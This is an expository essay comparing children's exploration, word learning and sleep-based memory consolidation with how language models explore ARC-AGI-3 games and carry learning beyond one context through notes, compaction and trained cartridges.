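A child who spends more time with a puzzling toy will probably learn something even by pressing levers at random. Cook, Goodman and Schulz (2011), in *Where science starts*, therefore tested whether children choose informative actions. They built on a standard measure of how much a learner can expect to find out from an action:

expected gain = Σ P(result | action) × (uncertainty before − uncertainty after the result)

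The sum runs over the possible results. Uncertainty is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

Suppose that half of all beads make a machine play music, and that two new beads joined together make it play. At least one of them must work, which leaves three equally likely possibilities: the first works, the second works, or both do. Putting the pair back on the machine provides no new information. Testing the first bead alone provides an expected 0.92 bits of information. If 95% of beads work, the same test provides only 0.28 expected bits, because both beads in the pair probably work.

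Cook and colleagues gave 60 preschoolers, with an average age of four and a half, a problem of this kind. Some children saw four beads each make a machine light up and play music, while the rest saw only two of the four do so. Every child then saw two new pairs of beads set off the machine, one pair that could be pulled apart and one that was glued together.

The children who had seen every bead work rarely tested the new beads separately. Those who had seen only some work were more likely to pull the separable pair apart and try the beads one at a time. All the groups had pulled beads apart about equally often while warming up, so the difference does not come from a general liking for pulling things apart. In a second experiment, with only a glued pair available, some children turned it so that just one bead touched the machine, though nobody had shown them how.

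These results seem to conflict with the ramp study described earlier, in which many eight- to ten-year-olds changed several things at once. Cook and colleagues suggest that school experiments involve more variables, and that children's existing beliefs about the subject can hide how well they reason about evidence. They also do not think that preschoolers explicitly understand experimental design. A four-year-old may separate two beads because one is puzzling, but be unable to explain why a comparison of ramps is unfair.

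### How exploration changes with age

Adults often explore less than children, which can keep them from discovering that an early conclusion was wrong. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task* (2022), Emily Liquin and Alison Gopnik used a game in which some choices earned rewards and others lost them. An early loss could lead a player to avoid a whole class of objects, including some that were worth choosing. The greedy learner in the two-button example made a similar mistake.

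In a study by Liquin and Gopnik, preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults and learned the true pattern better. Like the adults, they expected to lose something by exploring, but they explored anyway. When the researchers gave each group the sort of evidence the other had gathered, each learned as the other had. The children's advantage evidently came from the evidence they collected rather than from a better way of interpreting it.

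Exploring more does not always bring higher rewards. In *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization*, Anna Giron and colleagues (2023) studied 281 people aged 5 to 55 as they searched for high rewards on a grid where neighbouring squares had similar values. The researchers fitted a model with three main quantities: how far a player generalised from one square to its neighbours, how strongly uncertain squares attracted the player, and how random the player's choices were.

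Young children generalised less than adults, were more attracted to uncertain squares, chose more randomly and earned less. Their generalisation, attraction to uncertainty and randomness changed quickly during childhood and levelled off by adulthood. Giron and colleagues compared this development with optimisation algorithms that start with large random changes and gradually make smaller ones. The two looked much alike, but none of the algorithms reliably found a better strategy than the adults' own.

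Wide exploration makes sense for someone who has many years to use the results. A language model exploring within a context has much less time to use what it finds, unless something carries the findings forward. In a game with a fixed number of moves, adult-like behaviour may earn a higher score, even if the player would learn more by behaving like a child.

### Children and artificial learners on the same tasks

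Most comparisons between children and AI use different tasks for each. *Exploring Exploration* (Kosoy and colleagues, 2020) proposed testing both in DeepMind Lab, a 3D environment already used to train artificial agents. In early experiments, children aged about four to six first explored mazes freely and then looked for a goal.

The children's choices mostly matched depth-first search, in which a searcher follows one path to its end before going back to the most recent unexplored turn. The match was slightly closer when the children had a goal. The project was small and unfinished, and a child whose choices match an algorithm's isn't necessarily using that algorithm. The project's main contribution was a way to record children's and agents' moves in the same form.

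Kosoy, Gopnik and colleagues later built a virtual version of the "blicket detector", a machine that psychologists use to study how children learn causes. Some blocks, called blickets, set it off. Depending on the rule, this takes either one blicket or two together. A child who works out the kind of rule can learn about new blocks faster. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), they found that children explored this environment differently from an agent that always chose the most informative action. A related paper, *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022), found that many leading machine-learning methods of the time had trouble when the kind of rule changed.

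*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave language models the same test. The models reliably identified the rule in which one blicket is enough, but struggled with the rule that needs two, even when the evidence for it was as strong. Adults show a similar bias. *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* (Lucas and colleagues, 2014) found that four- and five-year-olds accepted the less usual two-blicket rule more readily than adults did. GX-Chen and colleagues concluded that the models drew inferences like adults and unlike children, perhaps because the models learned the bias from text that adults wrote. Current models may do much better, but the result is a reason to compare errors as well as scores.

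Children have also tried versions of the original ARC puzzles, which François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In *Do Large Language Models Solve ARC Visual Analogies Like People Do?* (2024), Gustaw Opiełka and colleagues wrote simpler puzzles suitable for children. Both children and adults outperformed most of the language models tested. Young children and models sometimes made the same mistake, copying part of the puzzle as the answer. Among the other errors, people's more often showed a partial grasp of the rule, while models' more often came from combining the given grids in some simple way.

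Those models are now far out of date. The best models of late 2026 score about 98% on the original ARC puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The puzzles also present all the evidence at once, so they cannot test what a solver would choose to investigate.

### How the ARC-AGI-3 games work

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, designed ARC-AGI-3 to test exploration. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games, each on a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can use up to five keys, undo a move or select a square. The player gets no explanation of what the keys do, which shapes are objects or how to win.

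The games rely on some basic knowledge that psychologists think people have from early in life, such as that objects persist and collide, and that some of them pursue goals. The designers left out words, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go". They also avoided copying existing video games.

Each game has several levels, starting with an easy introduction. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. For example, a player who has learned that one shape pushes another may later need to push it past a moving obstacle. The designers aimed for random play to solve a level less than once in 10,000 attempts, with exceptions for some opening levels.

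The scoring counts actions, including those that the player uses to explore. For each completed level,

level score = (human baseline / actions the model used)²

with a cap slightly above 1. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%. The test stops a model at five times the baseline, when its score for the level would be only 4%. Thinking between actions costs nothing.

Later levels count for more, so a model can make real progress and still get a low score. In a six-level game, the last level has six times the weight of the first. A model that completes the first three levels at the human baseline and then gets stuck scores 29% for the game. If it needs twice as many actions on those three levels, it scores 7%.

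### What the human baseline measures

The human players were members of the public in San Francisco. ARC Prize did not select them for skill at puzzles or set out to test children. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. No one played the same game twice. The reported number of participants varies from 458 to 486.

ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, which means that at least two people completed each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games. All ten people who played one game completed it, but only two of the 14 who played another did. ARC Prize designed the private games, which determine official scores, to be harder than the public ones.

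The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it represents a typical successful player. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's count but found that luck affected it too much. Switching to the median raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

The players also had a reason to finish games but weren't paid to save moves. Someone who tries six keys to see what they do may learn in as few minutes as someone who thinks for a long time and tries two. This scoring favors a model that deliberates at length before each move, even if it doesn't learn more quickly or cheaply.

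### From under 1% to 100%

At the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any model, 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.8% on 9 July, and Claude Opus 5 raised it to 30.2% on 24 July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored close to 100% with the Provider Adapter, the harness that preserves a model's reasoning and compacts long histories.

GPT-6 Astra did much worse with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only what it writes in its replies. In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported ARC Prize's latest results, which show similar gaps for other models. The last column here gives each model's best score on ARC Prize's leaderboard.

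| Model | Standard harness | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

A model can do well on the older puzzles and still do badly at the games. In October 2026, the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89% on the original ARC puzzles and 61.3% on a harder set of the same kind, but only 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3. For such a model, inferring a rule from evidence that someone else has selected seems much easier than gathering the evidence and using it over many moves.

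With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that the difficult part for a leading model is understanding a game, and that once it does, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could complete the games.

GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run was efficient in actions but expensive. It cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games in the set, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses.

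### Why keeping its reasoning helped a model learn

OpenAI investigated the harness after GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result. The model had beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed, so its failure at small puzzle games was surprising. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two ways the standard harness removed what the model had learned.

First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move but kept the moves and the short notes beside them. If the model had pressed a key to test whether a blue square was a switch, it might later see the key press but not the reason for it. It therefore had to interpret the game again on each turn.

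Second, the harness deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 squares, so about 42 grids fill that space even if the model writes no notes. One late level in a public game takes people about 50 actions. Before finishing a level, the model could therefore lose its record of how that level started and of the earlier levels that had introduced the rules.

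OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and used compaction, which replaced a long history with a summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from the published human games that the average tester would score 48%. The company had an interest in its model scoring higher, but ARC Prize later found an even larger effect in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra.

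Those tests also suggest that the record of play matters apart from the private reasoning. With its reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with the standard harness, which kept only the model's notes, and 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, which kept more of its history. At the highest setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. Extra thinking helped much more with the standard harness, possibly because the model was using it to work out again what it had already discovered.

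A harness can also make a model's learning more explicit. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write the rules of each game as a program. The model checked the program's predictions against everything that had happened so far, corrected the program, and used it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the public games with its weights unchanged. This score is slightly inflated because the researchers reran games on which the model scored below 80, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result.

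GPT-6 Astra's shorthand notes served a similar purpose without a special harness. One short line recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. When ARC Prize let the model write code for a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find a route, then one each for combat and moving patrols, and finally one to check its predictions against the game. The human players had neither code nor a notepad, so this result reflects the model and its tools together.

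A custom harness can also contain its designers' knowledge of the games. In tests before the launch, one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but left it at 0% on another game. ARC Prize therefore keeps harnesses built for its games off the official leaderboard. This objection applies less to retained reasoning and compaction because OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products.

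### What the models may have brought to the games

Some of the improvement during 2026 may come from training on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this happened with the older ARC puzzles. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard colour code, in which green is 3 and magenta is 6, even though the prompt didn't mention it. A developer can also have a model generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and train on the solutions.

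ARC Prize tried to prevent this by keeping 110 of the 135 games private and making them different from the public ones. A model could not have memorised the rules of a game it had never encountered, but it could still have learned useful habits in training, such as trying each key once, watching what moves and looking for a change that ends the level. The Adaptive Agent described earlier gained its exploration skills by training on billions of simulated tasks.

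People also bring habits to the games. An adult who has played video games will expect levels, obstacles and a way to win, and will probably try to reach anything that looks like an exit. It is therefore fairest to say that GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of new games in its context, using general skills from training. Most of those rules are new combinations of familiar ideas, one of the grades of novelty described at the start, because the designers limited the games to basic notions such as objects and collisions.

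The games are also simpler than most places where a child explores. They are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. One clean test is enough to learn what a key does, as it was with Schulz and Bonawitz's levers. A child who wants to know what makes a baby brother laugh gets results that vary from one attempt to the next. The games are also turn-based, and each has a fixed goal.

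### Finding a goal and inventing one

Models in ARC-AGI-3 are told that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win, but no player is told how to win. The level ends when the player succeeds, which confirms the success. The model has to discover an objective that a designer has already chosen.

*ARC-AGI-3* uses "goal-setting" to mean identifying desirable future states without explicit instructions, partly from the player's own drive. ARC Prize (2026) likewise says that the games reward players who can set their own goals when the objective is unclear. This is true of intermediate goals, such as finding out what a red square does before knowing whether it matters. But every intermediate goal serves the instruction to win, and the player can drop it when it stops helping.

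Children often invent goals that serve no other purpose. A child walking home may decide not to step on the cracks in the pavement. The child makes up the rule and any consequences of breaking it, so there is no hidden rule to discover. The child may then make the game harder by hopping, or change the rule when a friend joins in.

In *Not Playing by the Rules* (2023), Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz found that four- and five-year-olds acted efficiently when they simply had to fetch or find something, but took on unnecessary effort when the same task was part of a game. Such play would score poorly on ARC-AGI-3. Chu and Schulz suggest that it may help learning in the long run, because children who set themselves odd problems meet situations that efficient children would miss. Their experiments did not measure any later benefit, though.

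Software can produce goals of this kind from human examples. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2025), Guy Davidson and colleagues asked adults to invent games in a simulated room with objects such as balls and blocks. They translated each game into a program that awards points, then built a system that learned what the human games had in common and searched for new ones. Raters could not tell the system's games from human games of similar types.

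This system generated goals because its designers built it to do so, and it did not go on to play the games. A child invents a goal, pursues it and decides when it has become boring. A language model can also write a list of games when a user asks for one. To test whether it invents goals as a child does, researchers could place models and children in the same simulated room with no task, no score and no mention of winning. They would record whether each participant set itself challenges, kept trying after failing, and made a challenge harder once it was easy. Afterwards, they would give all participants an unexpected problem in the same room to see whether they had learned anything useful from the challenges they invented.

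The next ARC benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, may cover part of this. ARC Prize plans to launch it in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will require new ideas as well as known ones. But finding an original solution to a problem that someone else has set is different from choosing the problem. Faisal also reports that ARC Prize credits the leading models of 2026 with being able to work through open mathematical problems exhaustively once people have formalised them.

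## How children retain what they learn

Children can work out within seconds what a new word refers to, but they often forget it within minutes. Lasting memory usually takes repetition and, according to much of the evidence, sleep.

### Learning a word and losing it

In *Acquiring a Single New Word*, Carey and Bartlett (1978) had nursery teachers use an unfamiliar colour word in passing. A teacher pointed out two trays, one red and one olive green, and said, "Bring me the chromium one. Not the red one, the chromium one." Nineteen three-year-olds heard the word this way once. Seven to ten days later, a different adult showed them nine colours and asked for the chromium one.

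Eight of the 19 picked olive, but so did 30% of a group who had never heard the word "chromium", probably because olive looked odd beside the more usual colours. Some children had learned part of the meaning. Eight could reliably answer questions such as whether "cold" is a colour, and four of these accepted "chromium" as a colour while rejecting the made-up word "tearval". The children heard "chromium" twice more about ten weeks later. By then, some treated it as another word for green. Others knew that olive had its own name but could not remember it, and only one child had learned the word completely.

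Carey and Bartlett called the first step "fast mapping" and the slower learning that follows "extended mapping". Fast mapping became famous, although Swingley (2010), in *Fast Mapping and Slow Mapping in Children's Word Learning*, points out that fewer than one in ten of the children in their study seem to have linked "chromium" to olive. Later researchers made the task easier by teaching more directly, testing sooner and offering fewer choices.

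Even a partial fast mapping depends on what the child already knows. Carey and Bartlett compared their results with those of Mabel Rice, who taught colour words to 11 children of similar age who knew none. These children needed an average of 85 trials just to learn to say "red" when shown a red object. Like the adult who understands "tebbin" at once, the chromium children could fit the new word into what they already knew.

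In *Fast mapping but poor retention by 24-month-old infants*, Horst and Samuelson (2008) tested whether children who choose the right object for a new name also remember the name. They showed two-year-olds two familiar objects and an unfamiliar one, and asked for "the roke". The children chose the unfamiliar object 69% of the time, presumably because they knew names for the other two. Five minutes later, the researchers asked for it again among objects that were all equally new to the child, and the children did no better than chance. In a shorter version with only one new name, 12 of 20 children chose correctly at first, but only three of those 12 did so again after five minutes, when guessing would have produced four.

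The children did remember some names when an adult also named the objects directly. Handling the objects beforehand helped too. In *Object and Word Familiarization Differentially Boost Retention in Fast-Mapping*, Kucker and Samuelson (2010) let some two-year-olds play with the objects for a minute or two before the naming task. Of the 13 who then chose correctly, ten still did so five minutes later, compared with six of 18 who had instead heard the new words in advance and eight of 18 who had no preparation. With more support, children can remember words for much longer. *Remembering New Words* (2013) reviews an experiment in which just over 60% of three-year-olds remembered a word after a month if the adult had shaken the object, repeated its name and had the child say it. Without this help, about 10% did.

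Much of the forgetting happens too early for sleep to prevent it. Munro, McGregor and colleagues (2012) taught eight invented words to 49 children, who averaged 33 months old, and asked them to say each word after various delays. Accuracy fell sharply within a minute and again by five minutes, then stayed about the same for days. The researchers concluded that the main obstacle was forming the memory.

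A definition in a model's context stays intact until the context ends, when the model loses it completely. The children in the chromium study kept fragments, and ten weeks later most of those who had learned something built on those fragments.

### Fast and slow memory in the brain

Consolidation is the process that turns a recent, fragile memory into a lasting one. The best-known account of it is the theory of complementary learning systems, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995. They argued that the brain needs two kinds of memory because one network cannot both learn single events quickly and protect what it already knows. The process has three steps:

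1. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores an event after one experience. Only a few of its cells respond to any one event, so similar events overlap little and are less likely to overwrite each other.
2. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus replays the pattern of activity from the event. Brief bursts of fast activity there tend to coincide with bursts in the cortex, the brain's outer layer.
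3. Each replay slightly changes the connections in the cortex. Because replays of the new event are mixed with older memories, the cortex gradually finds connections that suit both.

The cortex has to change slowly because many memories share its connections. Suppose a tiny network judges whether an animal can fly by adding a number for "bird" to a number for the species. It starts with 1 for "bird" and 0 for each species, so robins score 1, meaning they can fly. The network then trains only on penguins, which should score 0. Each correction changes both numbers equally, so the network ends with 0.5 for "bird" and −0.5 for "penguin". Penguins now score 0, but robins score only 0.5.

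If the network instead alternates between robins and penguins, making small corrections each time, it settles on about 0.67 for "bird", 0.33 for "robin" and −0.67 for "penguin", which gives robins a score of 1 and penguins a score of 0. McClelland and colleagues showed the same effect in a larger network, also using penguins.

In 2016 Dharshan Kumaran, Demis Hassabis and McClelland updated the theory in two main ways. They proposed that replay can favour surprising or rewarding events, and that the cortex can learn quickly when new information fits existing knowledge. The second change was partly a response to experiments in which rats that had learned where to find several flavours of food could learn where to find a new one after a single trial.

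Brain scans of adults give the theory some support. *Consolidation of vocabulary is associated with sleep in children* (Henderson, Weighall and colleagues, 2012) describes a study in which unfamiliar words produced a strong response in the hippocampus. Words learned the day before produced activity in the cortex like that for ordinary words, but words learned the same day did not.

A context window resembles the hippocampus because it takes in individual items immediately, without disturbing older knowledge. Ordinary language models have no equivalent of replay, although developers have built methods that imitate it.

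### Learning before and after sleep

Infants may need sleep to find the pattern behind examples. In *Naps Promote Abstraction in Language-Learning Infants* (2006), Rebecca Gómez, Richard Bootzin and Lynn Nadel played 15-month-olds recordings of an invented language for 15 minutes at home. Each phrase had three words, such as "pel wadim jic", and the first word predicted the third. Four hours later, the infants who had stayed awake preferred the word pairs they had heard before. The infants who had napped preferred phrases that followed whichever pairing they heard first in the test, whether or not they had heard it before. They seemed to have learned that the first word predicts the last, but not which words went together.

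In a follow-up, *Nap dependent learning in infants* (2009), Almut Hupbach and colleagues tested infants a day after they heard the language. Infants who had napped within four hours of hearing it remembered the general pattern, while the others showed no sign of remembering anything, even though they had also slept overnight.

Henderson and colleagues tested 53 children aged 7 to 12 at English boarding schools. The children learned 16 invented words, such as "biscal", that resembled real ones, hearing each word 18 times. One group learned them in the morning and the other in the late afternoon or evening. In later tests, the children heard the first syllable of each word and tried to supply the rest.

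| Group | Change over the first 12 hours | Change over the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | +4 points (awake) | +28 points (asleep) |
| Evening | +36 points (asleep) | +5 points (awake) |

The four-point gain was not statistically significant. Both groups recalled still more words a week later, without further lessons.

The children also had to detect short pauses inside familiar words such as "biscuit". After a night's sleep, but not before, they were slower to do this if they had learned a similar new word, such as "biscal". Henderson and colleagues infer that "biscal" had joined the children's ordinary vocabulary and was competing with "biscuit". This inference is less secure than the recall result, because the difference between the groups at 12 hours was significant when the researchers compared words but not when they compared children. Some later experiments have found such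 competition immediately after learning, so sleep may not be necessary for it.

Tiredness is unlikely to explain the difference between the evening and morning results, because the groups had performed equally well straight after learning. Sleep also shields new memories from a day of lessons and conversation, which could prevent a loss but does not easily explain a gain of 36 points. By contrast, when the children practised a motor skill, pressing keys in a repeating sequence, they got faster over the week with no sign that sleep was responsible.

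*Goodnight book* (Williams and Horst, 2014) studied younger children using stories that contained two invented objects, a sprock and a tannin. Of the 48 three-year-olds, half heard one story three times and half heard three different stories. Every child heard each object's name 12 times. Half the children in each group then took their usual nap.

The table shows how often the children picked the right picture out of four when both invented objects were present. A child who recognised the two objects from the stories but could not tell which was which would score 50%.

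| Stories and nap | Immediately | 2.5 hours later | A day later | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same story, nap | 67% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Same story, no nap | 79% | 58% | 87% | 63% |
| Different stories, nap | 38% | 71% | 79% | 75% |
| Different stories, no nap | 38% | 25% | 25% | 38% |

Among the children who heard different stories, those who napped and those who didn't started with similar scores, but only those who napped improved. However, each group had just 12 children, and Williams and Horst did not assign naps at random. The children who napped were those who did so every day, and they may differ from the others in other ways.

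### Replications and null results

*The Role of Sleep in Retention of New Words* (Esterline and Gómez, 2021) compared 58 children aged three and a half to four and a half, some of whom still napped on most days. Regular nappers needed a nap to retain new words, but children who had largely given up napping retained them equally well whether they slept or stayed awake. This makes the storybook result harder to interpret, because the children who stayed awake in the storybook study also no longer napped regularly, yet some of them remembered almost nothing.

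Other studies have found a benefit from sleep. In *Slow wave sleep in naps supports episodic memories in early childhood*, Lokhandwala and Spencer (2020) report that 22 preschoolers remembered a storybook better after a nap than after staying awake, and still did the next day. The improvement was larger in children who spent more of the nap in deep sleep. In *Consolidation of vocabulary is associated with sleep in typically developing children*, Smith, Gaskell and Weighall (2018) found a link between sleep and remembering new vocabulary in 29 typically developing children, but not in 23 children with dyslexia.

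*Sleep and Selective Memory Consolidation in Infants* (Hermesch, Seehagen and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered replication with 68 children aged 15 or 24 months. The researchers showed the children how to assemble two toys in three steps each, then randomly assigned them to nap afterwards or to stay awake for at least four hours. A day later, the children who had napped did not reproduce significantly more steps than those who had stayed awake. The two-year-olds averaged 2.75 of the three steps, which left little room to improve. When the researchers added 69 children who had learned the same steps from a video, the nap had a significant but small effect.

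*Sleep forms flexible context representations in toddlers* (Bastian, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence for a benefit from sleep as more mixed in young children than in adults, a difference researchers often attribute to children's immature hippocampus. Results in adults also vary, and *To sleep or not to sleep?* (2023) found no effect of sleep on how well young adults learned words from context. On balance, schoolchildren's recall of new words gives the strongest support for a benefit from sleep, while the size of the benefit from naps is uncertain.

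### Abstraction, links and room for more

Consolidation changes memories as well as storing them. The infants who napped had lost the exact word pairs but kept a more general pattern. Forgetting detail helps with new examples, but it can also create errors. *Who Did It?* (2026) reviews evidence that sleep can produce false memories. In the standard test, people hear a list of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", and later recall a related word, such as "sleep", that was not on the list.

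Consolidation also appears to link new material to old. *Word Learning by Preschool-Age Children* (2022) reports mixed evidence on whether children with larger vocabularies gain more overnight because they have more words to link to. In *Growing up with interfering neighbours* (2020), the children with the largest vocabularies usually improved least overnight. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which children initially remembered "regby" better than invented words that resembled no real word, perhaps because they already knew "rugby". A week later, they remembered the other words almost as well. Prior knowledge may help most when a memory forms, while consolidation may do more for memories that start out weak.

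These links can help with later learning. Bastian and colleagues let 28 toddlers explore two rooms and then either nap or stay awake for about 90 minutes. The toddlers then hid puppets in containers in each room and looked for them five minutes later. After a nap, they looked less often in the container that would have been correct in the other room, but they did not find significantly more puppets. The nap came before the hiding, so it could not have strengthened their memory of where the puppets were. Bastian and colleagues suggest that it strengthened their memory of the rooms, which they then used to avoid mixing up the new hiding places.

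Sleep may also restore the capacity to learn. According to one theory, learning strengthens connections between brain cells during the day, and sleep weakens them overall while preserving the important ones. *Contributions of memory and brain development to the bioregulation of naps* (Spencer and Riggins, 2022) proposes that young children need naps because their immature hippocampus stores memories inefficiently, and that they stop napping as it matures. This would explain why only regular nappers in Esterline and Gómez's study needed the nap, but it is still a hypothesis. Compaction also frees space in a model's context, but it doesn't change the network that does the later learning, as consolidation does in a child.

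### Lost events and lasting skills

Most adults remember nothing from before about the age of three and relatively little from the next few years. Yet they still have skills they learned in that period, such as walking, talking and recognising a dog. Similarly, a pretrained language model can use the word "dog" but usually cannot identify the documents it learned the word from.

Patricia Bauer and Marina Larkina (2014) recorded three-year-olds talking with a parent about recent experiences, such as a trip to the zoo, and asked about the same events years later. Children aged five to seven remembered more than 60% of them, while those aged eight or nine remembered fewer than 40%. The memories had formed and lasted for several years before becoming inaccessible. Children also rapidly get better at recalling events from their own lives during the same period, according to *Habitual sleep is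 associated with both source memory and hippocampal subfield volume*.

One explanation for early forgetting is that the hippocampus is still developing. *Cortico-Hippocampal Oscillations Are Associated With the Developmental Onset of Hippocampal-Dependent Memory* reports that in rats, memories that depend on the hippocampus do not fully emerge until the fourth to sixth week after birth. The rapid growth of new cells in the hippocampus may also disrupt existing memories. Katherine Akers and colleagues (2014) found that slowing this growth in infant mice made them forget less. Some forgotten memories may still exist but be normally inaccessible. Axel Guskjolen and colleagues (2018) brought back a forgotten fear in mice by artificially activating the cells that had been active when the mice learned it.

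An early experience can also help an animal later even if the animal doesn't consciously remember it. Bastian and colleagues describe rats that explored a place in infancy and were better at learning where objects were in that place as adults.

Children with hippocampal damage can acquire factual knowledge despite poor memory for events. Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues (1997) studied three young people whose hippocampus had been damaged, one at birth, one at age four and one at age nine. They could not reliably recall what had happened during the day, but they attended ordinary schools, learned to read and write, and acquired factual knowledge within the low average to average range. These cases are hard to reconcile with a simple version of complementary learning systems, in which all lasting facts begin as hippocampal memories of single events. However, the damage was only partial,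 so the remaining tissue may have supported enough replay for the children to retain facts they met many times.

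## How models carry learning beyond one context

Once a child has consolidated a word, the child can use it without hearing the definition again. Developers have tried to give language models a similar ability by saving text for later contexts, saving the models' internal states, and changing their weights.

### Measuring what survives

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, a study from ByteDance and Zhejiang University, define three measures that apply to any of these methods:

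context gap = score with the material − score without it

consolidation rate = (later score without the material − original score without it) / context gap

retention rate = later score on other tasks / original score on other tasks

Suppose a model correctly answers 10% of questions about tebbins and morling without the definitions and 90% with them, so the context gap is 80 points. Its developers then train the definitions into its weights, and it answers 70% correctly without them in its context. It has kept 60 of the 80 points, a consolidation rate of 75%. Its score on a general-knowledge test falls from 60% to 57%, a retention rate of 95%. An ordinary model in a fresh conversation would have a consolidation rate of 0% and a retention rate of 100%.

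The consolidation rate means little when the context gap is small, because a change of a few points can push the rate far above 100% or below zero. A model that does badly even with the material in its context also has nothing to consolidate. Zhang and colleagues call this a capability failure rather than a memory failure.

### Carrying text forward

In the simplest method, the harness saves the model's notes, or whole conversations, for later contexts. If the saved text no longer fits in the window, a search system retrieves the pieces that seem most relevant to the current request. Within a single long task, compaction replaces the history with a summary. None of these methods changes the weights, so they cannot damage the model's existing knowledge, and a person can read the notes and correct them.

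Notes on past attempts can help a model with new tasks. Zhang and colleagues collected attempts at simulated customer-service tasks and condensed them into short lists of successful strategies and common mistakes. With these notes in its context, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, succeeded on 64.7% of new tasks, up from 60.3%. But when a Qwen model had notes about household tasks in its context, its performance on unrelated tests fell to 86% of the original level.

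A summary can sometimes replace the original text. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked a 7-billion-weight Qwen model questions about documents of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. It answered 32.5% correctly with no document, 38.0% with the full document and 39.3% with a summary. The test had only 40 documents of this length. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, wrote the summaries, so the result does not show how well a model can summarise for itself.

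*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) found that summaries and other ways of shrinking the context lost more. On questions about medical records and scientific papers, the quality of answers had already begun to fall when these methods halved the memory the context took up. Whoever writes a summary has to guess which information later questions will require, which is easier for some documents than for others.

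Retrieval has a similar weakness. Suppose a user asks for a picnic menu, and a saved note records that a cousin who always comes along can't eat nuts. A search for "picnic" may miss the note, because the model has to think about who will be there to see that it's relevant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model might use knowledge stored in its weights in such cases without a search. They add that repeated searches can also find indirect connections, and that it is still unknown whether weights do better.

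Carried text also takes computation every time the model uses it. Eyuboglu and colleagues measured how many tokens per second one graphics processor could produce with an 8-billion-weight Llama model. The peak rate fell by a factor of 77 when the context grew from 1,000 tokens to 120,000.

### Saving the model's internal state

A developer can save the keys and values that a transformer computes for a document and load them later, so the model doesn't have to process the document again, but they still take up just as much memory. Eyuboglu and colleagues replaced these keys and values with a much smaller set, called a cartridge. Training adjusts only the numbers in the cartridge and leaves the model's weights fixed.

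They first trained cartridges to predict the document's text. The cartridges memorised it almost perfectly in 107 times less memory, but the model then answered other kinds of questions badly. Their second method, called self-study, worked better:

1. Show the model a short section of the document and have it write a question about the section, then an answer. Generic prompts ask for different kinds of question, such as requests for a summary or for a practical use.
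2. Run the model on this exchange with the section in its context, and record the probability it gives to each possible next token.
3. Run it again with only the cartridge, and adjust the cartridge to bring the two sets of probabilities closer together.

The last two steps are a form of context distillation, in which a model without some material learns to imitate a copy that has it. Matching the copy's full set of probabilities gives the model more information than copying the finished answer, and it raised the chrF score on Kalamang translation from 24.9 to 33.5 with the same practice exchanges.

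Across several tests, cartridges matched the quality of ordinary in-context learning while using 38.6 times less memory on average. They also let a model use a text too long for its context window. The full source text of the Kalamang grammar is 484,000 tokens long, and the Llama model's window holds 128,000. The model translated 11 chrF points better with a cartridge made from the whole book than with as much of the book as would fit in the window. The cartridge worked about as well as giving the model a 60,000-token version from which people had removed everything irrelevant to translation. The model could also load two cartridges together, made separately from two companies' annual reports, and answer questions that needed both.

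Making one cartridge took about 30 minutes on eight high-end graphics processors, so the method is better suited to a document that many people will ask about than to a passing conversation. A cartridge also works only while it is loaded. Something still has to choose the right one, as with a saved note, and without the Kalamang cartridge the model is no better at the language than before.
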